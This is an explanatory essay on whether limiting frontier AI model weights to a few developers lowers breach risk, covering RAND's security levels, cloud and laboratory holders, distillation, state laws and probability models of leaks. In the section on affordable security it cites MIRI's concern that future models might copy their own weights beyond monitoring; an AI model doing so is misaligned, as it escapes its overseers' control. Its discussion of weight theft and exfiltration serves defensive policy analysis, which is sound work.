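# Whether Limiting Frontier Model Weights to a Few Developers Lowers the Risk of a Breach

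## Model weights, who holds them, and what counts as a breach

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on text, code and images. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and let customers query them remotely. Others, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish weights for anyone to download.

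Anyone who obtains a closed model's weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Governments, companies and researchers therefore disagree about who should have the weights. Some would leave them with a few developers that protect them well. Others point out that each permitted copy is another place the weights could leak from, and that some organisations will guard their copies less carefully than the best do. Others doubt that restriction adds much security and prefer wide release. In this debate, "access", "leak" and "holder" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

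### What weights are, and why nobody can call a copy back

A language model answers a question by running it through a long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the learned numbers in those operations. Training adjusts them over a vast number of examples until the outputs come closer to what the developers want. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts their number in the billions. At two bytes each, a trillion weights would take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

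Frontier model weights are expensive to produce. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights also carry the benefit of the training data and accumulated engineering techniques, which a rival would otherwise have to assemble separately.

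Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of making the model. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. To use the model, the thief then needs computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of which operations come in which order), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights themselves. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). That estimate is for 2024 models and leaves out the difficulty of finding suitable hardware, but making a model still costs far more than misusing a stolen one.

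The size of model weights helps the defender a little because, according to RAND, terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a short document. If the only outgoing line carried one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to send. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over whether such bandwidth limits work in practice, since a model that serves the public has to send out a great deal of data anyway.

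Developers who publish a model's weights cannot rescind access to them afterwards, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Websites that host models can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has kept. Developers also cannot force a fix onto copies that other people run. A stolen copy is just as hard to withdraw or fix, and a thief lacks the legal, commercial and reputational reasons for caution that a company has.

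Legal demands can still reach some copies that have left the developer's control. Very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA observes, and legal demands are more effective there than on a private laptop. But they can only hinder a copy's use, not restore the developer's control over the file, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

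### Holders and users

A holder is an organisation that has a usable copy of the weights on machines it controls. A user is a person or organisation that sends queries to a model but has no copy.

The distinction matters because it affects how the developer can respond. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. It could not have banned these people if they had downloaded the weights instead of using Claude through accounts.

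Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of sharing a model from closed to open. At the closed end, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. At the next levels, they can use it through an application, then through an interface that accepts requests from their own software, then through a service that lets them fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes). All of them, including customers with a fine-tuned version, are still users because they don't receive the weights. If the developer offers the weights for download, the model becomes open-weight, and anyone may hold the weights.

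NTIA describes intermediate arrangements in which a developer might give weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public. A university that received a copy this way would be an authorised holder. "Restricted access" can therefore describe a model held by one company or by thirty laboratories, so it is worth asking which an advocate of restriction means.

### Who holds the weights of a closed model

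The first holder is the developer, which keeps more than one copy of the weights. RAND distinguishes between the systems a company uses to train a model, study it, run it internally and serve it to the public. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how a model's exposure changes over its life. During training, the weights keep changing and stay within a small number of tightly managed clusters of machines. When the model goes into service, the developer copies a finished version to many machines, often in other companies' data centres, where it stays in memory for long periods.

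Cloud companies are the second kind of holder. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a service through which customers query models from several developers. According to AWS's *data protection* page, AWS keeps a separate account for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates, and after the developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software that runs it into that account. AWS owns and operates the accounts, and the developers cannot enter them. Since a model cannot run without its weights, AWS holds the weights too. AWS called Bedrock's protection of weights "industry-leading" in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which announced the return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to the service, but this is a vendor's description of its own product.

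Microsoft is another, older example. Palazzolo, Holmes and Heeter reported in *Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage* that Microsoft had access to the weights of GPT-4. They wrote while Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, several generations of models ago, so their report doesn't establish which weights Microsoft holds today.

Renting hardware makes it harder to say who holds the weights. When a developer runs its software on a cloud company's machines, the developer controls the program, while the cloud company controls the building, servers and wiring. Jain and colleagues treat this hardware as outside the developer's control, and they cite earlier experiments in which researchers reconstructed models by observing the traffic between chips. A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that keeps the machine's operator out, reduces the exposure. By their account, however,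 most public serving runs without one, and even with one the weights are unencrypted in the graphics chips' memory. It therefore seems right to count the cloud company as a holder too, though one that is harder to steal from.

Government laboratories are the third kind: OpenAI, for instance, has delivered weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

There appears to be no public register of who holds which closed model, so any list of holders that an outsider draws up is a minimum. AWS's description of its accounts does not give the number of model copies in them or the number of employees with access. RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly disclose everything about their defences, but Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had made no public commitments on security at all.

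### Breach, unauthorised use and distillation

A breach is any event in which weights reach someone not authorised to have them. An outside hacker may steal them. An insider, meaning someone with legitimate access, may leak or steal them, willingly or under pressure. Someone may also accidentally leave a copy where others can get it.

The breadth of this definition explains an apparent conflict between two sources. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had irreversibly leaked, referring to a model from Meta and one from Mistral. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. Both statements can be true if a leak need not be a theft. Either event is a breach, because the weights end up in the same hands. The absence of documented thefts may be weak evidence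 that none has occurred, since RAND also reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

Unauthorised use of a model is different from theft of its weights. Suppose a developer offers a powerful model to a few selected companies, and an outsider uses an employee's password to ask it questions. The outsider may do real damage, but the developer can cancel the password, read the logs and tighten the safeguards. After that, the outsider has only the answers already obtained. The same goes for a legitimate customer who gets the model to break its rules.

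Distillation falls between the two, and people often call it theft. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 ways to steal weights because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. On the narrower definition, distillation is not a breach, because the distiller ends up with new weights and the teacher's weights never leave their servers. (Model extraction, which tries to reconstruct the original weights from a model's answers, would be a breach if it succeeded.) A distiller needs only to be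 a user, so limiting who holds a model's weights, even to a single developer, would not make distillation harder.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the debate relies on a scale that RAND published in 2024 for rating how well a holder protects its weights. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker that the system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attack the system should stop | Typical attackers |
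|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who pick no particular target |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
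| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of them | The most capable states, on their few most important targets |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 must also have every measure from the three levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, and RAND names insiders among the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and that Reuters could not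 verify the claim.

The scale rests on the judgement of experts, 32 of whom RAND interviewed, and on published examples of attacks. It is not based on measured rates of theft, so nobody knows by what percentage moving up a level cuts the risk. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state.

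A security level also describes a system rather than a whole company. An organisation might guard its main servers to SL3 but leave a forgotten copy of the weights on a research machine at SL1. RAND points out that the weights can then still be stolen, however good the other defences are. In practice, a holder's level is that of its least protected copy.

### Three comparisons

"Should only a few developers have the weights?" could be asking for any of three comparisons.

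The most familiar comparison is between limiting weights to a few developers and releasing them openly. The chance of a breach is an odd thing to measure in this case, because publication gives everyone what a breach would give the thief. The relevant measure is how much harm follows when everyone has the weights. NTIA calls this marginal risk, meaning the risk that widely available weights add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. The security of developers' servers still matters, but only because it affects how long closed weights would stay closed.

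Comparing a few developers with just one assumes that the weights stay closed, and the question is how many companies should train frontier models. With one company there are fewer targets, but far more depends on that company's competence. Somebody would also have to stop the others from training, which no rule about sharing copies can do.

A single model's weights can be held by its developer alone or by the developer and authorised outside organisations. The only difference between the two cases is how many organisations have the weights. The developer can decide this for itself by declining to hand over a copy, though it may lose customers or computing capacity.

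Evidence for one comparison does not carry over to the others. Showing that cloud hosting adds risk, for example, does not show that two developers are more dangerous than one. If developers guard their weights badly, that is a reason to guard them better, but it does not by itself justify publishing them.

Having many copies of one model is also easy to confuse with having several developers that each hold a comparable model of their own. If three developers each have one frontier model and two cloud companies both serve all three models, five organisations hold weights, in nine combinations of holder and model. Removing one cloud company leaves four organisations, six combinations and all three models. Removing one developer and all copies of its model instead also leaves four organisations and six combinations, but only two models.

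When three developers each keep a model with the same three cloud companies, removing one cloud company or one developer reduces the number of holders equally. Either change also leaves a thief who would accept any frontier model with six opportunities instead of nine. But for a spy who wants one particular model, removing a cloud company eliminates one of three places to steal it, while removing a rival developer eliminates none. The remedies differ too, since a developer can write security terms into its contract with a cloud company but cannot impose them on a competitor. The nine opportunities are also not independent, because a break-in at one cloud company might expose all three developers' models. The separate accounts that AWS keeps for each developer are a barrier to this, unless the intruder has reached the team that operates all of them.

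## The case for keeping weights with a few well-secured developers

People who want a few developers to keep frontier weights rely on five claims. Hostile users are certain to get weights that a developer publishes, but only might get weights it keeps private. A developer that keeps the weights can monitor use of the model, cut off abusers and repair its safeguards. Good security is expensive, so few organisations can afford it. Governments can inspect and help five companies more easily than five hundred. And a leak should be easier to trace if only a few organisations have a copy.

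The claims about certainty and control support keeping weights closed, whether five developers hold them or fifty. Only the claims about cost, inspection and tracing favour a small number of holders.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on the risk that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, made a large part of this case in its response to an NTIA request for comments. MIRI was concerned mainly with future models and believed that the models of early 2024 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. But it wanted to set a precedent that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm.

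### Publishing weights makes hostile access certain

MIRI argued that once a developer has published weights, anyone can use them, including malicious or careless people. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made the same point and added that people with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune a published model to give it dangerous abilities. The developer's own safety tests therefore don't show how the model will behave after other people have changed it. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* reports a similar argument from proponents of restriction, who think that limiting access to models trained on biological data might make it harder for newcomers to do harmful design and synthesis work.

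The benefit of restricting weights depends on how likely a breach is. If there is a one in three chance that someone steals a closed model's weights while they are still dangerous, keeping the model closed prevents hostile access in two cases out of three. If the chance is nine in ten, it prevents hostile access in only one case out of ten. Even if a spy agency steals the weights, it may keep them to itself, so a theft could do less harm than publication.

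Restriction can also delay hostile access that it cannot prevent. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, and MIRI noted that it seemed about as capable as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in March 2022. From this gap, MIRI roughly estimated that publicly available weights might match the closed models of early 2024 by early 2026. Public models catch up partly because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, by MIRI's figure, so after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the original computing.

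A delay is useful if people prepare in the meantime. Seger and colleagues argued that developers should not publish some highly capable models "at least initially", because society may become better able to cope with them and safety methods may improve. Advocates of openness doubt that the benefits of a delay outweigh its drawbacks. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the first author of RAND's study of weight security said, as a reason to value the delay, that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it doesn't matter much that its developer has a better one a few months later.

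Securing weights does not protect the knowledge used to create them, however. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but these techniques are in code, documents and researchers' heads, and employees can reveal them in conversation. A rival that learned them would still have to train its own model, but might save years of work. Restricting weights could therefore delay rivals less than it seems to, even without a breach.

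### What a developer can do while it keeps the weights

A developer that runs its own model can check users' queries, the model's answers and any fine-tuning. MIRI suggested that other AI systems could do this checking automatically, so that employees would not have to read people's conversations. If people run the model on their own computers, the developer cannot do these checks or make them install fixes. Seger and colleagues pointed out that malicious users have good reason to refuse such fixes.

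In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models only with Microsoft. It let other organisations query its most capable models remotely so that the weights and source code would "remain controlled". OpenAI has since delivered weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory too, so a developer that accepts this argument may still share its weights with more organisations.

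A developer that keeps a model's weights can set different rules for different users, which NTIA calls "structured access", and can widen access in stages as it learns what people do with the model. It can no longer do either once it publishes the weights.

One drawback is that outside researchers cannot study the model as freely. MIRI accepted that such research helps to reduce risks, and thought this was a good reason to be more open with the models of the time. For more dangerous models, it proposed that the US government pay for limited access to their internal workings, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing power. Researchers could then examine a model without taking a copy of its weights.

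MIRI did not think monitoring would catch everything. It may well be easier to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, than to prevent all of them. Control also becomes harder when somebody else runs the model. Developers cannot enter the AWS accounts that serve their models, so they presumably depend on AWS for some information about how the models are used there. A contract can require an outside holder to pass on warnings and install fixes, but the developer has to trust the holder to comply. The argument from control therefore gives developers some reason to have few outside holders, though it has little bearing on how many developers there should be.

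### Who can afford good security

MIRI thought that weights are generally safer in fewer places because each place can have more protection. It gave the example of running a model on consumer devices, which would give more people lawful access to a file they could share and give attackers more machines to target. It also worried that future models might copy their own weights to a place where nobody could monitor them. Major developers may eventually learn to prevent this, but MIRI expected smaller or less careful organisations to be less able or willing to take the precautions.

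Some of RAND's recommendations show why larger companies have an advantage. To reach SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the staff, whichever is larger. A company with 5,000 employees would need 250 people, while a start-up with 100 would need 24, almost a quarter of its staff. RAND also recommends that at least one team member have first-hand experience of attacks by capable states, and that the company hire an elite, well-funded outside team to try to break in. For SL4, the security team must be able to discover software flaws that nobody has reported.

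Small organisations can share some of these costs by renting. RAND recommends that they use large, trusted security platforms, because tools they build themselves are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. But renting works less well at the higher security levels. SL3 calls for machines that the organisation shares with no one else, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet some of the requirements for SL4.

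It is therefore plausible that only a few organisations can afford strong protection, but they may not buy it. The highest levels of security are expensive, and they also slow a developer down by making it harder for researchers to work with the model and with one another. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hinder this work most. A company racing to release its next model has a reason to delay such measures, and MIRI itself warned that competition may lead developers to neglect security.

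Nevo's account from 2024 suggests that weak security was a real problem at AI companies. He thought they were working towards central control of all copies of their weights, a very basic precaution in his view, but had not fully achieved it. He also described machine-learning software as less secure than other software, partly because everyone was rushing to market. Knowing how well the leading developers protect their weights today requires evidence beyond their wealth.

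### Fewer copies and fewer people inside one organisation

RAND's advice to AI companies seems to support having few holders. RAND recommends that a company keep all copies of its weights on a limited number of systems where it can control and monitor access. At SL2, the company must keep copies on servers, never on laptops, and either block stray copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, it may have one copy each for training, research and serving the public, but several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy.

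RAND would also reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. Its SL3 benchmark has different limits for different kinds of access:

| Kind of access | Most people allowed |
|---|---|
| Running one's own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

The experts RAND consulted disagreed on these numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Nevo called it a painful trade-off, since model developers, engineers and researchers who study how models work all need to use the weights in some way.

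Restricted interfaces make the trade-off easier. RAND suggests, for instance, that a researcher could run any code on the weights but receive only one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to extract a terabyte. A compressed or partial copy might be almost as useful to a thief, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. One person could extract that much in about eight years, but 50 people could do it in two months if they pooled their allowances. Companies therefore need to limit the number of accounts and the combined output, as well as each person's output.

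If all holders were alike, having fewer of them would lower the risk of an insider leaking the weights. With 20 people allowed to copy the weights at each organisation, three organisations would have 60 such people and thirty would have 600. Even if each person is unlikely to leak the weights, the chance that at least one will grows with the number of people.

But RAND was advising each organisation on how to guard its own model, and a company can follow that advice perfectly while ten others hold the same weights. RAND also allowed for more than one holder, since one of the five settings where it said weights need protection is a separate organisation that runs the model independently.

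Removing an organisation's copy is also more disruptive than removing an employee's access. The employee can usually keep working through a restricted interface, but a laboratory without its own copy may have no other way to use the model on secret data. A developer that can no longer run the model on a cloud company's machines may not have enough of its own to serve its customers.

Organisations differ in how many people they give access to the weights, so the number of organisations can be a poor guide to the number of people who could leak them. One developer that gives 300 employees access exposes the weights to three times as many people as five organisations combined that each allow 20. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. Cutting the number of people with access at such a company could reduce the risk from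 insiders more than removing the weights from an outside organisation that gives access to only a few.

### A short list for governments to inspect

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well a company protects its weights. MIRI therefore wanted public authorities to monitor and audit developers so that competition would not make them lax. Seger and colleagues recommended that governments use liability law, licences and fines to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, because developers may not adopt them voluntarily. They added that governments would first have to build the capacity to do this.

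Governments may also need to provide practical help. RAND thought that reaching SL5, the highest level, would probably require help from national security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took a similar view of the strongest protection for techniques, which may involve shielded buildings and staff vetting to government standards. Some of these preparations could take years. A government with enough specialists to help three companies this way probably cannot help thirty.

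The case for limiting weights to a few developers is strongest if a government can secure a few developers better than it can secure many. If it could bring three developers up to SL4, but could only get thirty to SL2, limiting the weights to three would mean fewer targets and better protection at each. This advantage depends on somebody having the authority to demand SL4 and check that the developers have reached it. Without that authority, limiting the number of developers doesn't guarantee that those holding the weights are well secured.

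### Which laws require developers to protect weights

The best-documented American duty to secure model weights is in California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The duty applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders.

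SB 53 sets no security level. A company writes its own framework, though it must explain how it takes account of national and international standards. If it promised only modest protection and kept its promise, it would seem to satisfy the wording of this clause. Breaking the promise, or making materially false statements about keeping it, would violate the law and could bring civil penalties. The company may remove details from the public version to protect its security if it keeps the full text for five years. The law does not require an outside inspection of the company's defences.

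California's rule on reporting "critical safety incidents" does not cover every theft of weights. Unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it under this rule. When an incident does count, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.

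Another gap in SB 53 is that it imposes its duties only on whoever trained a model, so a cloud company or laboratory that has a copy of somebody else's model has no duty under the law to protect it. If the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a developer could also soon match a model that took 10^26 operations while staying below the law's computing threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

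New York legislators took a different approach in the RAISE Act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. Under such a duty, a court or regulator could find a company's security inadequate even if the company had done everything it promised. The group was describing the bill as the legislature had passed it, and the final text may differ. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

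Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers must provide this security as well as describe it. But neither Article 55 nor SB 53 specifies what kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop, so neither requires anything as definite as SL3 or SL4.

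Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a federal law that would let agencies start setting formal standards and then hold companies to them. RAND's security levels might be a starting point, although RAND said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An agency that adopted them would also have to decide what SL4 and SL5 require, which the experts could not agree on. Existing law thus gives some support to the argument that a small group of developers can be held to account, but the most demanding part of that argument depends on rules that governments have not yet written.

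### Tracing a leak

A leak is plausibly easier to trace when few developers hold the weights, but this claim has received much less attention than the others. The closest support is RAND's advice on keeping records. Even at SL1, a company should record which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2 it should store the records in a system where nobody can edit them, and at SL4 it should protect them with hardware. RAND also recommends telling employees about the monitoring to deter theft.

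These records help a company find out which of its own accounts accessed a copy. If several organisations hold the same model, investigators would have to compare records from all of them, which is easier with three than with thirty. Some holders might be abroad, or reluctant to admit a failure. If every holder received an identical copy, the leaked file may not reveal which holder it came from. A developer could in principle make small, harmless changes to each copy so that it could recognise the source. Unless the thief erased the changes, the developer could use them to identify the holder among thirty as well as among three, and the advantage of having few holders would largely disappear.

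Investigators can trace a leak only after somebody notices it. Nevo described the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, when hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with the updates of a widely used program. They installed more malware in over 200 organisations, including Microsoft and the cybersecurity company FireEye, and went undetected for about 14 months. Tracing may deter an employee who could lose a job or go to prison, but it probably matters less to a foreign intelligence service. By the time anyone identifies the source, the thief may have been running the model for months.

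## The case that every added holder is another place to leak from

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. If five organisations hold the same model and four guard it perfectly, a leak from the fifth still exposes it. Each new holder adds machines and people that could leak the weights, and may be less careful than the existing holders.

Someone who accepts MIRI's reasons for keeping weights closed can still object to how many organisations receive a copy. The objection applies to cloud companies, government laboratories and universities, however good their reasons for wanting the weights. With some changes, it also applies to a group of developers that each have their own frontier model.

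### Why one leak can be enough

Leaked weights are as easy to copy as the originals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary who obtained a model's weights could strip out its safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. After that, a second leak of the same weights would add little risk. A second leak would matter more if the first thief were a spy agency that kept its copy secret.

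In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of risks for people who write AI safety standards, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) described leaks that happen after a developer gives access to a select group, such as researchers at other institutions. They wrote that this risk can increase as more people gain access, and that the source of a leak also becomes harder to identify. Such a leak can happen without a break-in if a developer lends the weights to outside testers, researchers or companies trying an early version, and one of them passes the weights on without permission.

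The entry is two paragraphs long and gives no estimate of how fast the risk grows. Gipiškis and colleagues meant the catalogue as a checklist and did not claim that all the risks in it were equally likely or severe. They also wrote about people rather than organisations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that even a single developer gives many people access.

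An extra copy can weaken protections that work well elsewhere. In another entry in the catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues observed that bandwidth limits work only if they cover every outgoing connection at every place that stores the weights. A developer that slows its own connections gains little if a partner keeps the same weights behind a fast one.

### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose that a holder has a probability p₁ of a breach in a given year. Its chance of getting through the year safely is 1 − p₁. If breaches at different holders are independent, meaning that a breach at one makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that every holder gets through safely is the product of their separate chances. The chance of at least one breach is whatever remains:

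P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ is an instruction to multiply together the terms for all the holders.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures here are invented to show how the formula works. If four holders each have a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, the chance that all four stay safe is 0.98 to the fourth power, or 92.2 percent, and the chance of at least one breach is 7.8 percent. Adding a fifth holder that is just as careful raises the chance of a breach to 9.6 percent. If the fifth holder instead has a 15 percent chance of a breach, the total rises to 21.6 percent, about the same as if eight careful holders had been added.

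The differences grow if the holders keep their copies for longer. Over five years, the chance of at least one breach is 33 percent with four careful holders, 40 percent with five, and 70 percent with four careful holders and a careless one. A short loan is therefore less risky than a permanent copy. If a laboratory with a 15 percent yearly risk deleted its copy after three months, its risk would be about 4 percent, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the year.

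The formula shows how risk accumulates, but not whether it is large. If each holder's actual risk were 0.1 percent a year, going from four holders to five would raise the total from 0.4 to 0.5 percent. A developer might reasonably accept that increase in return for more computing capacity.

The calculation also assumes that a new holder leaves everyone else's risk unchanged, which may be wrong. Suppose a developer serves its model from its own machines and has a 4 percent risk of a breach. It moves this work to a cloud company with a 2 percent risk, and its own risk falls to 1 percent because it has fewer machines to protect. There are now two holders, but the combined risk is about 3 percent, down from 4. An added holder is always another place to leak from, but it can still make a leak less likely if it reduces the existing holders' risk by more than it adds.

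### When attackers look for the weakest holder

Attackers can choose the holder with the worst protection. If a thief can make only one serious attempt a year and knows which holder that is, the yearly chance of a breach is the chance that an attack on that holder succeeds. If an attack on any of four holders has a 2 percent chance of success, adding a fifth with the same protection leaves the risk at 2 percent, but adding one where the chance is 15 percent raises it to 15 percent.

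This is the weakest-link model. If it is right, a developer can add any number of careful holders without adding risk, and a longer list matters only because it is more likely to include a careless one. The model assumes that the thief knows who is careless. A thief who picked one of the five holders at random would succeed only 4.6 percent of the time. A capable attacker can probably learn a lot by probing several organisations before choosing one, so the actual rate may be closer to 15 percent than to 4.6. But if there are many attackers, or one that makes many attempts, even the careful holders will face some attacks, and the result moves back towards the independent case.

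A holder's precautions can also send attackers to other holders. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with burglar alarms. If a burglar picks one of ten identical houses at random, each has a one in ten chance of being burgled. Once one owner puts up a sign advertising an alarm, the burglar avoids that house and the chance for each of the others rises to one in nine. Hidden precautions have the opposite effect, because burglars who know that some houses have alarms, but not which ones, may avoid the whole neighbourhood.

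A developer that advertises its excellent security might push a thief towards a partner that holds the same weights. The developer loses control of its model whichever copy is stolen, so it has a strong reason to care about its partners' security as well as its own.

### When holders share a flaw

Holders may use the same software, chips and suppliers, in which case their risks are not independent. Suppose four careful holders run the same program, and each holder's entire 2 percent risk comes from the chance that somebody finds a hole in it and uses it against all of them. In any given year, either all four lose their weights or none do, so the chance of at least one breach is only 2 percent. If about half of each holder's risk came from the shared program and the rest from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one breach would be 4.9 percent.

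The table below gives the chance of at least one breach in a year, using the same invented figures. In the last row, the careless holder has the shared flaw and also makes its own mistakes.

| How breaches happen | Four holders at 2% | With a fifth at 2% | With a fifth at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently at each holder | 7.8% | 9.6% | 21.6% |
| One attack a year, on the weakest holder | 2% | 2% | 15% |
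| One attack a year, on a holder picked at random | 2% | 2% | 4.6% |
| Through a flaw that all holders share | 2% | 2% | 15% |

In these cases, a careful fifth holder adds at most 1.8 percentage points to the risk of a breach, while a careless one adds between 2.6 and 13.8.

A flaw shared by several holders could let one attack breach all of them, but it doesn't change the average number of holders breached. With four holders, each with a 2 percent chance of a breach per year, the average is 0.08 a year whether the breaches come one at a time or all together. If all four have the same model, the three extra copies are of little use to the thief, so it is better for the holders to be breached together than separately. If they have four different models, one successful attack could take all four.

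Sharing software may also change each company's own risk of a breach. A hole that opens several companies at once is more useful to an attacker than a hole that opens one, so more people will look for it, though more people may also be trying to find and fix it.

### When the holders have different models

A thief who breaks into the least careful developer may come away with an inferior model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests valuing such a theft by the cost of training a model of the same level. According to a figure it cites, this cost falls about fourfold a year, counting both better training methods and cheaper computing. At that rate, stealing a model that cost $100 million to train would save the thief about $25 million if the theft happened one year after training, and about $6 million if it happened two years after.

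Combining these figures with the earlier probabilities allows a comparison between a careful leader and a careless laggard. If the leader has a new $100 million model and a 2 percent risk of theft each year, its average yearly loss is $2 million. A laggard with a 15 percent risk and a model worth $25 million to a thief loses an average of $3.75 million, so it is still the greater concern. If the laggard's model is two years old, its average loss falls below $1 million. In this example, the leader becomes the greater concern once the laggard is about a year and a half behind.

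A thief also has to pay to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a future in which developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead use a hundred times as much computing when the model answers questions. A thief who wanted to use a stolen model as heavily as people use the leading ones would then spend far more running it than the developer spent training it. Stealing weights would therefore be less worthwhile, whoever held them.

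Training cost is a poor measure of danger, however. Nevo argued that a dangerous model stays dangerous when better ones exist, which would mean that a leak from a lagging developer could do as much harm as one from the leader. Gipiškis and colleagues made a similar point about deliberate release. If one developer releases a model without restrictions, malicious people can use it instead of the similarly capable models that other developers restrict. The other developers' precautions then do little to stop misuse, though they still keep valuable work away from competitors.

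None of this applies to a cloud company or laboratory that holds a copy of the leader's own model, because someone who steals from a careless partner gets the same weights as someone who steals from the developer.

### Why holders may spend too little on security

A holder pays for all of its own security but suffers only part of the harm from a leak. Suppose a company has a 2 percent yearly chance of a leak that would cost it $100 million and cost everyone else $900 million. Eliminating this risk is worth $2 million a year to the company and $20 million to society as a whole. If the necessary security costs $5 million a year, buying it would benefit society overall but lose the company money.

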